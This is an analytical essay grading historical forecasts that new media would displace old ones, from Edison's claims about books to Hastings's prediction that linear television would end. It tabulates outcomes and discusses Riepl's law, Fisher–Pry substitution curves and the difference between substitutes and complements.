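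Graders can still set the threshold for Hastings's 2022 forecast before anyone knows the result. Taken literally, the forecast requires that no channels remain in July 2032. A more generous threshold would be less than 5% of television time. To reach that by August 2032, linear television would have to lose 5.2 percentage points a year, slightly less than the six points a year it has lost since August 2024. As a proportion of its remaining share, however, it would have to lose 28% a year, more than twice the recent rate of 13%. The forecast is therefore on course to meet the 5% threshold if linear television keeps losing about six points a year, but not if its losses shrink in proportion to its share.

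The 2014 forecast covers only broadcast television, which has held up better than cable. Broadcast's share fell from 22% in August 2024 to 17.5% two years later, while cable's fell from 26.3% to 18.9%, according to Rijo and MediaPost's *August Nielsens*. If the "age" of broadcast television ends when its share drops below 10%, it would still be just above that level in August 2030 at the recent rate of decline. Nielsen's new method would raise the starting point and make both thresholds harder to reach.

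| Forecast | Due | Outcome so far | Slip | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilder, 1994: television industry will not survive the century | 2000 | Broadcast and cable had 36.4% of US television time in August 2026 | 26 years overdue | Wrong extent |
| Hastings, 2013: internet television replaces linear "over the coming decades" | No date, but 2033 at the earliest | Streaming at 49.6% in the US | None | Not yet due |
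| Hastings, 2014: broadcast television lasts until 2030 | 2030 | Broadcast at 17.5% | None | Not yet due |
| Hastings, 2015: linear declines every year | 2035 | True of its share since 2021 | None | Not yet due |
| Netflix, 2021: linear "no longer mainstream" | "In a few decades" | Still more than a third of viewing | None | Not yet due |
| Hastings, 2022: end of linear television | 2027 to 2032 | Still more than a third of viewing | None | Not yet due |

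The 2013 forecast covered the whole world, so American figures alone cannot show whether it was right. Netflix's own example from abroad was Britain. In 2013 it wrote that the BBC was starting to programme more for its iPlayer app than for its channels, but a year later it changed this to the app "as well as" the channels. Netflix had exaggerated how far the BBC had moved, although the iPlayer audience was large and growing. Linear television could end in Britain without the BBC losing its viewers, if they moved to its app.

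In the United States, the outcome of Hastings's 2022 forecast depends heavily on sport. Shortly before he made it, ABC and ESPN, CBS and NBC renewed their NFL contracts. Next TV's *Netflix's Hastings* says that these run through 2031, but also that they last another 11 years, which would mean 2033. If they end in 2031, the NFL could leave the networks just before Hastings's ten years are up, but if they end in 2033, the networks would still have their biggest attraction at that point. Either way, the contracts don't guarantee an audience for broadcast and cable, because the networks can also stream the games and Amazon has already taken over the Thursday night package.

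The media professor Shelly Palmer thought only the NFL's departure could kill linear television. He then suggested that it might survive even that because it is free, as radio survived the loss of its national shows. Radio was still earning about $10 billion a year when he wrote. If broadcast television shrank to a role like radio's, the 2021 forecast could prove right and the 2022 forecast wrong.

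## How often the forecasts were right, and in which direction they erred

The cases so far contain 38 dated forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Eleven came true on time, seven came true late and 20 failed. In most of the errors, forecasters expected more displacement than occurred or expected it sooner. Seven of the eight forecasts that an old medium would hold out came true on time, compared with two of the 27 forecasts that a new medium would take over an old one's business.

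### The dated forecasts together

In the table, a "seller" sold or promoted the new medium, a "defender" worked for the old one or its workers, and "both" means the forecaster had a stake in each. Everyone else, including firms that sold forecasts, is an outsider. Slips are in years, and a plus sign means the event has still not happened.

| Forecaster | Interest | Claim | Due | Outcome | Slip | Grade |
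|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, 1913 | Seller | Books obsolete in public schools | 1923 | Schools kept books | 103+ | Wrong extent |
| Radio News, 1922 | Seller | Radio displaces the daily newspaper | 2001 | Newspapers survive | 25+ | Wrong extent |
| Edison, 1925 | Seller | Textbooks no longer the main medium | 1935 | Film did not replace them | 91+ | Wrong extent |
| Weber, 1929 | Defender | Cinemas return to live musicians | 1930 | Orchestras not restored | 96+ | Wrong direction |
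| Train, 1938 | Outsider | Homes have few books and read from film | 1988 | Homes never adopted microfilm | 38+ | Wrong extent |
| Variety contributor, 1949 | Outsider | Television takes radio's audience | 1957 | Benny's radio show ended in 1955 | None | Met |
| Coy, 1949 | Outsider | Network radio lasts more than three years | 1952 | It did | None | Met |
| Aylesworth, 1949 | Outsider | Network radio programmes wiped out | 1952 | Last ones ended in the early 1960s | About 10 | Late |
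| Aylesworth, 1949 | Outsider | Few independent stations left | 1952 | Number of stations grew | 74+ | Wrong direction |
| Radio manufacturers' president, 1949 | Both | Six million television sets | 1951 | 13 million | None | Met |
| Giuliano, 1975 | Outsider | Business use of paper declining | 1980 | Rose until about 2000 or later | Over 20 | Late |
| Giuliano, 1975 | Outsider | Most record-handling electronic | 1990 | Probably 1997 to 2005 | 7 to 15 | Late |
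| Pake, 1975 | Both | A screen on his desk | 1995 | Common by then | None | Met |
| Kodak managers, 1978 | Defender | Digital replaces film in the 2000s | 2009 | Digital cameras ahead in 2002 | None | Met |
| Turner, 1981 | Seller | Newspapers gone | 1991 | About 5,400 remain | 35+ | Wrong extent |
| Turner, 1981 | Seller | Newspapers' role "very reduced" | 1991 | Circulation halved by 2018 | Up to 27 | Late |
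| Barabba, 1981 | Defender | Film safe for about ten years | 1991 | Sales fell from 2001 | None | Met |
| Barabba, 1981 | Defender | Digital then replaces film | 1991 | 2002 | About 11 | Late |
| Valenti, 1982 | Defender | Two-thirds of homes without a video recorder | 1990 | Almost 70% of homes with a television had one | Not scored | Wrong extent |
| Tenner, 1988 | Outsider | Electronics keep driving up paper use | 1998 | They did | None | Met |
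| Gilder, 1994 | Outsider | Television industry does not survive the century | 2000 | It survives | 26+ | Wrong extent |
| Negroponte, 1995 | Seller | Digital information replaces print | 2000 | Print survives | 26+ | Wrong extent |
| PwC, 2000 | Outsider | Electronic formats 26% of US book sales | 2004 | E-books 0.5% of trade revenue in 2006 | 22+ | Wrong extent |
| PwC, 2000 | Outsider | $2.7 billion of US trade spending | 2004 | About 2012 | About 8 | Late |
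| Veronis Suhler, 2000 | Outsider | Little growth in consumer e-books | 2004 | Little growth | None | Met |
| Ballmer, 2007 | Seller | All reading on screens | 2017 | Paper survives | 9+ | Wrong extent |
| Ballmer, 2008 | Seller | No paper newspapers or magazines | 2018 | Both survive | 8+ | Wrong extent |
| Newspaper employee, 2008 | Defender | Papers survive with far fewer readers | 2022 | They did | None | Met |
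| Meyer, 2008 | Outsider | Newspaper industry collapses | Before 2043 | Readership falling fast | None | Not yet due |
| Ballmer, 2009 | Seller | Print "goes away" | 2019 | Print survives | 7+ | Wrong extent |
| Dawson, 2010 | Outsider | US print newspapers "insignificant" | 2017 | Probably the early 2020s | 4 or 5 | Late |
| Negroponte, 2010 | Seller | Printed books no longer dominant | 2015 | Print still dominant | 11+ | Wrong extent |
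| Cole, 2012 | Outsider | Almost all US printed papers gone | 2017 or 2018 | About 5,400 remain | 8 or 9+ | Wrong extent |
| Cole, 2012 | Outsider | National papers keep printing | 2017 or 2018 | They did | None | Met |
| PwC, 2012 | Outsider | E-books half of US book spending | 2016 | 14% of trade revenue | 10+ | Wrong direction |
| PwC, 2013 | Outsider | US e-books ahead of print | 2017 | 12.8% of trade revenue | 9+ | Wrong direction |
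| Hastings, 2013 | Seller | Internet television replaces linear | 2033 or later | 49.6% of US viewing | None | Not yet due |
| PwC, 2014 | Outsider | US "tipping point" for e-books | 2018 | E-book share fell | 8+ | Wrong direction |
| PwC, 2014 | Outsider | British e-books ahead of print | 2018 | A quarter of the forecast sales | 8+ | Wrong direction |
| Hastings, 2014 | Seller | Broadcast television lasts until 2030 | 2030 | 17.5% of US viewing | None | Not yet due |
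| Deloitte, 2015 | Outsider | Print about 75% of British book sales | 2015 | 83% | None | Met |
| Hastings, 2015 | Seller | Linear television declines every year | 2035 | True of its share since 2021 | None | Not yet due |
| Netflix, 2021 | Seller | Linear television "no longer mainstream" | "In a few decades" | Over a third of US viewing | None | Not yet due |
| Hastings, 2022 | Seller | End of linear television | 2032 | Over a third of US viewing | None | Not yet due |

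The table omits forecasts without a deadline, such as Sousa's, and forecasts too vague to grade, such as Lecht's prediction of offices with "less paper". It also omits forecasts for the 17 other places whose dates on Dawson's chart had passed by the end of 2025, because grading them would require advertising figures for each place.

A few of the grades are open to argument. The Variety contributor's grade is generous, since "taking" an audience has no threshold. The "late" grade for Dawson's United States forecast now looks more secure, though. MediaVillage's *Audio Steadies, Print Declines, and Out-of-Home Surges* estimates that American newspapers sold $5.1 billion of print advertising in 2025. Dudley (2026), in *A challenging year but signs of progress for local news in 2026*, reports a forecast by the advertising group WPP that implies only about $1.1 billion. MediaPost's *Poor Print*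 gives projected total media spending as $585 billion, so even the higher estimate is 0.9% of the total, well under Dawson's 2.5%.

### Which kinds of forecast came true

| Group | Forecasts | Met | Late | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: old medium gone or nearly gone | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Claim: new medium takes the larger share | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Claim: old medium shrinks, or new one takes a smaller share | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
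| Claim: old medium holds out or recovers | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Claim: how many people will have the new device | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Horizon: up to five years | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Horizon: six to ten years | 14 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Horizon: more than ten years | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Interest: seller | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Interest: defender | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Interest: both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interest: outsider | 20 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
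| All | 38 | 11 | 7 | 20 |

The clearest pattern is that forecasts of a smaller change got the direction right more often than forecasts of extinction or near-extinction. None of the 11 forecasts of extinction or near-extinction came true on time, and only one, Aylesworth's on network programmes, has come true at all. Four out of five forecasts of a smaller change eventually came true, but none did so on time.

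Sellers have the worst record, as none of their ten forecasts came true on time. But those forecasts came from only five forecasters, and seven of them predicted extinction. Outsiders who predicted extinction did little better, with one forecast coming true late and three wrong, so the boldness of the sellers' claims may explain their record just as well as their stake in the outcome does. There are too few forecasts from defenders to show much, and two of their three successes came from Kodak.

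Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with how far ahead the forecasts looked. The long-range forecasts appear most accurate, but there are only six of them. None of the 12 forecasts that predicted displacement within five years came true on time, and half of those 12 came from PwC.

Seven of the predicted events happened late, by a median of about 11 years. Another 19 have still not happened. If they are included, counting only the years they are overdue so far, the median delay is at least 11 years, and it will rise if they never happen.

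The overall success rate is 29%. If the 38 forecasts were independent and drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 45%, but they were neither. PwC made six of them, and giving each of the 24 forecasters equal weight raises the rate to 42%. Selection bias matters more. Adding five forgotten successes would raise the rate to 37%, while adding 17 failures from Dawson's chart would lower it to 20%. The sample supports the conclusion that extinction forecasts usually fail, but not a precise base rate.

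### Forecasts that expected too little

All 25 displacement forecasts that missed their dates were overpredictions. Only three dated forecasts erred the other way: Weber's, Valenti's on video recorders, and the radio manufacturers' on television sets. The radio manufacturers' forecast counts as met because sales passed the threshold. But most underpredictions have no deadline, since someone who expects an old medium to be fine has little reason to name a year.

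| Forecaster | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Belasco, 1919 | Films no threat to stage drama | Two-thirds of touring venues gone by 1927 |
| Weber, 1929 | Cinema musicians rehired | Half of theatre jobs gone by 1931 |
| New York Times, 1929 | Musicians' crisis over | Most losses came afterwards |
| Carter, 1945 | Few people would often watch films at home | Home video was the studios' largest source of revenue by 1990 |
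| Radio manufacturers' president, 1949 | Six million television sets by 1951 | 13 million |
| Warner, 1952 | Television's inroads short-lived | Cinemas lost about four-fifths of their weekly audience |
| Consulting firm, 1959 | At most 5,000 Xerox 914 copiers | More than 200,000 |
| Valenti, 1982 | A third of homes with video recorders | Almost 70% |
| US publishers, 1983 | Newspapers regain ground from television | Weekday circulation peaked in 1984 |
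| Easterly, 1993 | Newspapers' future "absolutely vital" | Print circulation fell 68% from 2005 to 2025 |
| Diller, 1994 or 1995 | "No such thing as real displacement" | Digital cameras displaced film |
| Ballmer, 2007 | iPhone at 2% or 3% of phones | 6% |
| Nieman Lab, 2009 | Kindle will fail | E-book sales rose tenfold by 2012 |
| Miller, 2014 | Local newspapers remain viable | Small weeklies made up most later closures |
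| Cole, 2018 | Newspapers' future bright apart from print | Web traffic and journalism jobs fell |
| PwC's magazine, 2018 | Audiobooks "a small niche" | Revenue passed that of e-books in 2024 |

Overpredictions outnumber underpredictions by eight to one among dated forecasts, but by roughly two to one when undated forecasts are included. The underpredictions were also large. The consultants' forecast for copiers was too low by a factor of 40, whereas PwC's error on e-books in 2013 was a factor of 4.

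David Easterly, president of Cox Newspapers, said in 1993 that the only newspaper companies in danger were those that "stand back". According to Elon University's record, Barry Diller, who ran the shopping channel QVC, told magazine publishers that fear of displacement was misguided, since films had survived television and cable had not ended the networks. Both examples were correct, but they showed only that the older media had survived, and cinemas had kept just a fraction of their audience.

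A columnist for American Journalism Review later called the headline of his own 1993 column "unduly optimistic". He had watched for competition from telephone companies and cable operators but had not foreseen the internet's growth. Newspaper executives had also worried about the wrong technology earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Old Demons at Bay*, three large newspaper companies began exploring videotext, an early way of sending text to home screens, around 1981. Within five years, many companies were dropping such experiments. One publisher correctly told colleagues that they had few real problems "in the short term".

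PwC also made a forecast that was, if anything, too cautious. It expected American newspapers' digital advertising to overtake print in 2026, according to America's Newspapers. WPP's figures imply that digital advertising had already reached about $7.1 billion in 2025, more than even MediaVillage's estimate for print.

### How larger studies compare

Researchers who checked whole sets of forecasts, rather than picking out famous ones, have found success rates from about a third to three-quarters. Most of those forecasts were about whether a technology would exist or spread, which is easier to predict than whether it would displace an existing one.

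The best-known set of forecasts is the list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called "very likely" by 2000 in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had materialised. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% passed. The pass rate was about 80% in computing and communication and no higher than 50% in any other field.

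The highest-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Neither involved an older technology disappearing. Pake's forecast of a screen on his desk would fit this group, but Giuliano's forecast that paper use would fall would not. The 80% figure therefore doesn't justify trusting a forecast that a digital medium will replace a printed one.

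Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90% to 95% of the estimates that these innovations would arrive by 2000. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading of that sentence but thinks they did expect about 90% to 95% of the forecasts to come true, twice as many as the panel judged to have done so.

Kott and Perconti gave the 81 military forecasts they assessed an average accuracy score of 0.76. They too found that forecasts were more accurate for information technology (0.87) than for weapons, vehicles and protection (0.65). They warn that their method ignores technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. A study of media forecasts that used the same method would leave out the columnist's failure to foresee the internet.

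Forecasts score lower in studies that grade their dates. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as correct only if the event occurred within a 30% margin around the predicted date. According to Kott and Perconti, 38% or 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead met this standard, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. None of the seven late media forecasts would meet it.

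Mullins (2018), one of Fye's co-authors, applied the same margin to forecasts of ten years or more in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* and did not find the same drop. Mullins could verify 435 of 761 usable forecasts, drawn from 16 documents on population, the economy, energy, technology and other subjects. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. Technology forecasts alone had a success rate of 37%. The funder had picked the documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may be why their forecasts did better than Fye's long-range ones. The margin also grows with the length of the forecast, reaching nine years either way for a 30-year forecast.

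In both studies, forecasters' dates were as likely to be too late as too early. This does not necessarily contradict the media record, because a dating error can be measured only when the event happens. Mullins's timing figures cover 236 forecasts and leave out another 187, including every forecast of an event that never occurred. The same method would leave out 19 of the 20 failed media forecasts, so it cannot show whether forecasters expect too much change overall.

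Experts sometimes predict that events will happen later than they do. In Mullins's data, 19 forecasts from expert panels came true about six years earlier than predicted, on average. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

### How the judge changes the score

The same forecasts can receive very different accuracy scores under different standards. Kott and Perconti's figure rises from 76% to 81% if every forecast that was at least half right counts as correct, and to 89% if a forecast counts whenever researchers were still making progress in the predicted direction. By that last standard, nearly all the failed forecasts about e-books and electronic newspapers would have counted as correct for years.

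Albright's judges disagreed widely about how many of the 100 innovations had arrived. They agreed most on specific forecasts, such as satellite broadcasting, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Mullins's researchers checked 32 forecasts from the same book against published evidence, using the 30% margin, and counted 12 (37.5%) as correct.

Forecasters who grade themselves tend to be more generous than outside graders. Ray Kurzweil rated 86% of his predictions correct, including 12 he marked "essentially correct" although they were a year or two off, while Luu rated 7% correct. The blog andyhinesight reports about 67% accuracy for its author, a futurist, and for colleagues. Even an honest self-assessment can be wrong. In *Jim's Predictions*, Jim estimates that his 1989 forecast that most new cameras would be digital by 1994 was four or five years off.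 It was eight years off, since digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002.

A forecaster can also score well by choosing easy questions. Luu scores the economist Bryan Caplan's predictions as 100% correct, mainly because Caplan bet against other people's bold predictions. The seven media forecasters who correctly expected an old medium to survive had the same advantage.

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes judging forecasts instead by whether people made better decisions with them than they would have made without them. Kodak's accurate 1978 forecast does poorly by that standard. Dawson defends his chart on similar grounds, saying it persuaded some newspaper boards to act. He may be right, but anyone whose alarming forecast failed could make the same defence.

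### A less selective sample

A better estimate would need forecasts collected without regard to whether they came true. For media, the closest available source is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates.

The Elon team searched books, newspapers and magazines for the names of 200 well-known internet figures and collected any predictions they found. This makes the sample less selective than a list of blunders, but not random. People who talked about the internet were more likely to expect it to change things, and Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte are over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The team did not grade the statements because in 2003 it was too early to judge most of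 them.

Readers can still use the database to pick out absurdities. The New Statesman (2016) recommended it to readers who wanted "to have fun searching through weird and wonderful predictions". A fair score would instead take these steps:

1. Select entries by subject. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists separate categories for newspapers, publishing, music, and television and film, but each statement appears in only one, so a scorer should search the general categories too.
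2. Draw entries at random and open each one, because the search results show only the first few lines.
3. Check the wording and date against the original. Elon dates Diller's speech to 1 January 1994, for example, but took it from a 1995 article.
4. Record how many entries have no deadline or threshold, instead of quietly dropping them.
5. Have at least two people grade the rest without seeing each other's marks.

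About 80 gradable forecasts would be enough to measure a success rate near 30% to within ten percentage points either way. To get 80, scorers would have to start with about 140 forecasts that had clear dates and claims, if they could verify 57% of them as Mullins did.

Two entries show how much work grading would take. In 1994 George Gilder wrote that within ten years the personal computer would "blow away the television model of centralization", according to Elon University. This forecast is easy to mark as wrong because broadcast and cable still dominated viewing in 2004. Roger Fidler of the newspaper company Knight-Ridder was more cautious. In 1993 he predicted that the flat, hand-held newspaper reader he was designing would not be "fully competitive" with print until about 2010.

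Fidler's forecast was almost exactly right if it meant a practical device that readers could buy, because Apple began selling the iPad in 2010. If it meant that as many people would read the electronic version as the printed one, it came true between eight and 14 years late. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults access local daily newspapers* found that 54% of people who got news from local dailies relied mainly on print in 2018, and 31% did in 2024.

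Expert surveys are another possible source besides the database. *Surviving in an Electronic World* (Massey, 1993) collected experts' predictions about newspapers through a Delphi study, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions and sees a summary of the replies after each. Elon University and Pew repeatedly surveyed experts about life in 2020, and Elon's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) compared some of the answers with what happened. It covered only eight trends, which its authors chose themselves, so it has some of the same selection problem as a list of famous forecasts.

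## Why some media outlast the forecasts and others collapse

Ten of the 11 forecasts that an old medium would disappear, or nearly disappear, were wrong. That count does not explain why photographic film collapsed in the 2000s while the printed book, whose end people had also forecast, still brings in about three-quarters of American trade publishers' revenue. The best-known general answer, from 1913, is that old media never disappear completely. Later writers have studied why people enjoy predicting the end of a medium, the mathematics of how new products spread, and who pays for a medium.

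### Riepl's law

Wolfgang Riepl, a newspaper editor in Nuremberg, proposed what he called a basic law, "so to speak", in the introduction to *Das Nachrichtenwesen des Altertums* (1913), his history of how news travelled in the ancient world. According to this law, once people have adopted a simple means of sending news and found it useful, even the most advanced means can never displace it "wholly and permanently". The older means survives but has to find other uses.

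He reasoned that people keep finding more to communicate, so every means of communication remains useful. The telephone had brought spoken messages back into wide use, but he thought it had not much reduced the use of letters or telegrams. People had even found a new use for smoke signals in 1910, when they used them to guide the aviator Jorge Chávez over the Simplon Pass in the Alps.

According to Meier's *100 Jahre Riepl'sches Gesetz* (2014), media scholars turned this remark into "Riepl's law" decades later. Some people have since used it to make forecasts. In May 2006 Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, wrote in his company's newspaper Die Welt that he believed in the law, and that the internet would therefore replace neither newspapers nor television. Neither has vanished, but the law doesn't predict how many copies a newspaper will sell, which a publisher also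 needs to know.

Photographic film passes Riepl's test because enthusiasts still buy it, even though Kodak's film business collapsed. Silent cinema also passes if occasional festival screenings with a live pianist count. But studios stopped routinely making silent films, and about half of America's theatre musicians lost their jobs within a few years.

The telegram is harder to reconcile with the law, although Riepl used it as an example. Meier lists the telegraph among the things that have disappeared, along with messengers, town criers and Minitel, an early French online service, and concludes that the word "law" is not really justified. The Technisches Museum Wien says in its history of Austrian telegraphy that e-mail and the internet replaced the telegraph. Riepl may have been right that the telephone had done telegrams little harm by 1913, but because his law includes the word "permanently",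 it also has to hold against later rivals.

No outcome could refute the law if its defenders can count bicycle couriers as messengers and text messages as a kind of telegram. Almost every old medium still has a few users or resembles something newer, and defenders could say that any medium that left no trace was never properly adopted.

The law can be tested only if someone sets a threshold for survival in advance. Suppose an old medium survives if it keeps at least 10% of its earlier use. American cinemas pass, since they kept about a fifth of their weekly audience after television arrived. Printed newspapers pass for now, with about a third of their 2005 circulation. The mass-market paperback fails, because publishers sold 21 million copies in 2024, about 5% of the 387 million they sold in 1979.

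Riepl's reasoning also applies better to some media than to others. Offices could move to screens for 25 years and still use more paper because the number of documents can grow almost without limit. People's free time is limited, so someone who watches an extra hour of streaming has an hour less for something else. Media that compete for that time are therefore less able to coexist than Riepl supposed.

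### The story of the dying medium

Ballatore and Natale (2015), in *E-readers and the death of the book*, ask why people keep forecasting the death of media when it so rarely happens. They call the "disappearing medium" a myth, meaning a story that helps people make sense of change, whether or not it is true. People are used to telling history as a series of endings and beginnings. When a new device upsets their habits, "the book is dying" is much easier to remember and repeat than an account of which kinds of book are selling less.

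This explains why enthusiasts and mourners both predicted that e-books would end print, and it helps explain why forecasters choose such drastic words. Negroponte welcomed the death of print, while the essayist Sven Birkerts feared that readers would lose a kind of wisdom that only literature in bound books could offer. Critics took little interest in the smell of paper until e-readers seemed to threaten it. Ballatore and Natale argue that digital enthusiasts judge a new medium by how much it displaces, so those who think e-readers are important are tempted to say that print is dead.

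Failed forecasts do not stop people from making the same prediction again. In 1996 Geoffrey Nunberg, the editor of a collection of essays on the future of the book, predicted that talk of the "end of the book" would sound "dated and quaint" by the end of the decade. In 2010, Negroponte was still predicting that print had only five years left.

But knowing why a forecast appeals to people does not show that it is false. People told the same story about film in 1981, after Sony demonstrated its electronic camera, and two decades later it came true. Ballatore and Natale accept that books might eventually disappear, but they go too far in treating predictions as neither true nor false. Only forecasts that are not yet due or are too vague can't be graded.

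Loughborough University's *The myth of the disappearing book*, a popular version of the article, is less careful and tells anyone still worried about printed books that they "may rest assured". This forecast may well be right, but its support comes from the many technical changes that books have already survived and from a fall in publishers' e-book sales, not from the analysis of the myth.

Forecasts that an established medium is safe can be just as unreliable. By 1996 the novelist Annie Proulx had said that nobody would ever sit down and read a novel "on a twitchy little screen". In Pew's 2025 survey, 31% of American adults said they had read an e-book in the past year.

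### Substitution curves

A substitution curve gives a date, which neither Riepl nor the study of myths can do. The standard version comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. Let *f* be the new technology's share of the market, so that the old one has 1 − *f*. The model uses the odds, *f*/(1 − *f*), which are 0.11 when the new technology has 10% of the market, 1 when it has half and 9 when it has 90%. It assumes that the odds grow exponentially:

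ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *a* + *bt*

Here *t* is time in years, *a* sets the starting point and *b* is the yearly growth in the logarithm of the odds. *Killer Technologies* (2019) explains that the odds form a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The share itself follows an S-shape, growing almost exponentially at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly near the end. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) mentions early uses of the model to study synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber and plastic replacing leather.

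Fisher and Pry found that their formula fitted existing data on a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well". But fitting a formula to a finished substitution is much easier than forecasting one. A researcher looking for examples of substitution is also unlikely to pick a product that stalled at 15% of the market.

American streaming is a good case to try because it is about halfway. StreamTV Insider's *Streaming surpasses broadcast, cable for first time in monthly US TV usage* (2025) gives its share of television time in May 2021 as 26%. According to Nielsen's *Streaming Reaches Historic TV Milestone, Eclipses Combined Broadcast and Cable Viewing* (2025), the share was 44.8% in May 2025 and streaming use had grown by 71% in four years. If total viewing was about the same in both months, the earlier share was 26.2%. The calculation then runs as follows:

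1. The odds in May 2021 were 0.262/0.738 = 0.355, and the logarithm of that is −1.036.
2. The odds in May 2025 were 0.448/0.552 = 0.812, with a logarithm of −0.209.
3. The logarithm rose by 0.827 in four years, so *b* is 0.207, or about 21% a year in logarithmic terms. The odds themselves grew by 23% a year.
4. A 90% share means odds of 9, with a logarithm of 2.197. At 0.207 a year, the remaining 2.406 takes 11.6 years, which gives January 2037.

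The first year of data is slightly below the curve, which gives 49.9% for May 2026, while Nielsen (2026) reported 48.6%. The error of 1.3 percentage points is small, and streaming's share had risen by a whole point since April alone, but it makes a large difference to the projected date. The logarithm of the odds rose by only 0.153 that year, and if it keeps rising at that rate, streaming will not reach 90% until 2041.

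A 90% share may also be impossible as Nielsen measures it. The "other" category, which includes video games, was about 12% of television time in May 2026 and 14% in August, according to Rijo. Unless it shrinks, streaming cannot reach 90% even if every channel closes. It makes more sense to compare streaming only with linear television. Streaming had 26% of television time and linear had 64% in May 2021, and four years later they had 44.8% and 44.2%. On that basis, streaming would have 90% of the two combined by the end of 2034.

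Streaming's share might also level off. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of models of how new products spread, includes versions with a saturation level, *m*, the largest share or number of users that the product will ever have. The odds then become *f*/(*m* − *f*). If *m* is 65%, the curve through the same two points gives 48.7% for May 2026, which is closer to the actual figure than the original curve's estimate. One month is far too little evidence to prefer this curve, but the data don't rule it out.

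| Version of the calculation | Streaming reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| Share of all television time, at the 2021–25 rate | January 2037 |
| Share of all television time, at the 2025–26 rate | Early 2041 |
| Share of streaming and linear television only, at the 2021–25 rate | Late 2034 |
| Share of all television time, with a ceiling of 65% | Never |

Nielsen's new method lowered streaming's share for February 2026 by 6.1 points, but subtracting 6.1 points from both of streaming's shares moves the date in the first row by only about a month. The greater risk is drawing a line from a figure produced by the old method to one produced by the new method. Nielsen has promised its clients revised figures for past months, which would allow the curve to be refitted properly.

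The curve also conflicts with Hastings's 2022 forecast that linear television would end in five to ten years. In the version that compares only streaming and linear television, linear would still have about 14% of television time in August 2032, well above 5%, which is already a generous threshold for calling it ended. Its share stays that high because the formula slows the decline as the old medium shrinks.

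### How the formula fails for e-books

E-books' share of American trade publishers' revenue rose from 0.5% in 2006 to 22.5% in 2012. The odds nearly doubled each year, and their logarithm rose by 0.68 a year, more than three times as fast as for streaming. At that rate, e-books would have had half of the market in 2014 and about 90% in 2017. Their actual share in 2017 was 12.8%. PwC's forecast that e-books would have half of the market in 2016 was also far too high, though its date was two years later than the formula's.

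The formula went wrong because its only ceiling is 100%, and e-books levelled off far below that. Adding a lower ceiling would not have helped much during the boom, because curves with ceilings of 25%, 50% and 100% look almost the same while a product's share is still small. Early data therefore contain little information about where growth will stop.

A forecaster who kept plotting the odds would at least have had an early warning, because e-books' share slipped to 21.4% in 2013, when the trend line put it above a third. The following year, PwC forecast a "tipping point" for American e-books.

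The formula does not explain why some lines are steep and others flat. According to *Killer Technologies*, Fisher and Pry thought the speed of a substitution depended on how unevenly matched the two competitors were, and was not a simple measure of technical progress. *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) derives a similar S-curve from falling prices. The curve's slope depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between two products when their relative price changes.

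### Substitutes and complements

Two products are substitutes if cheaper or better versions of one reduce demand for the other, and complements if they increase it. Digital cameras and film were substitutes, because digital photographs needed no film. Computers and office paper were complements for about 25 years, because people printed what they wrote, but Giuliano treated them as substitutes in 1975. Ballatore and Natale quote the sociologist Patrice Flichy's complaint that inventors "all too often" think in terms of substitution when they should think about how uses will shift.

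The relationship can also change, as it did for cinemas and their musicians when sound film arrived, and for computers and paper after about 2000. Computers increased the demand for paper in 1990, but a forecaster who assumed they still did in 2010 would have been wrong.

Substitutes are hard to tell from complements by looking at who uses them. People who like news tend to read it everywhere, so readers of a newspaper's website often read the printed paper too, even if the website is reducing the paper's sales. The economist Matthew Gentzkow studied this problem in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity* (2007), using surveys from the early 2000s of what people in Washington, D.C., read. In the raw data, The Washington Post and its website looked like complements. Once Gentzkow allowed for some people being keener on news than others, the two turned out to be substitutes. He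 estimated that the printed paper would have had about 27,000 more readers a day without the website, a few per cent of its readership at most.

A publisher could reasonably have found that small loss reassuring. But the surveys came from before the smartphone, and American weekday newspaper circulation then fell by 62% between 2004 and 2022, so the people who had already changed their habits were a poor guide to everyone else. They were a poor guide with e-books too, but in the opposite direction, because the first readers to switch did so very quickly and most of the others never followed.

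Older viewers may be leaving linear television too. Rijo reports that YouTube viewing on American televisions rose by 6% in August 2026, although total viewing fell, and that Nielsen attributed part of the rise to a 9% increase among people aged 50 and over. One month's figures cannot show whether these viewers watched less linear television as a result. But if older viewers keep moving to streaming, it may grow further than their past loyalty to channels would suggest.

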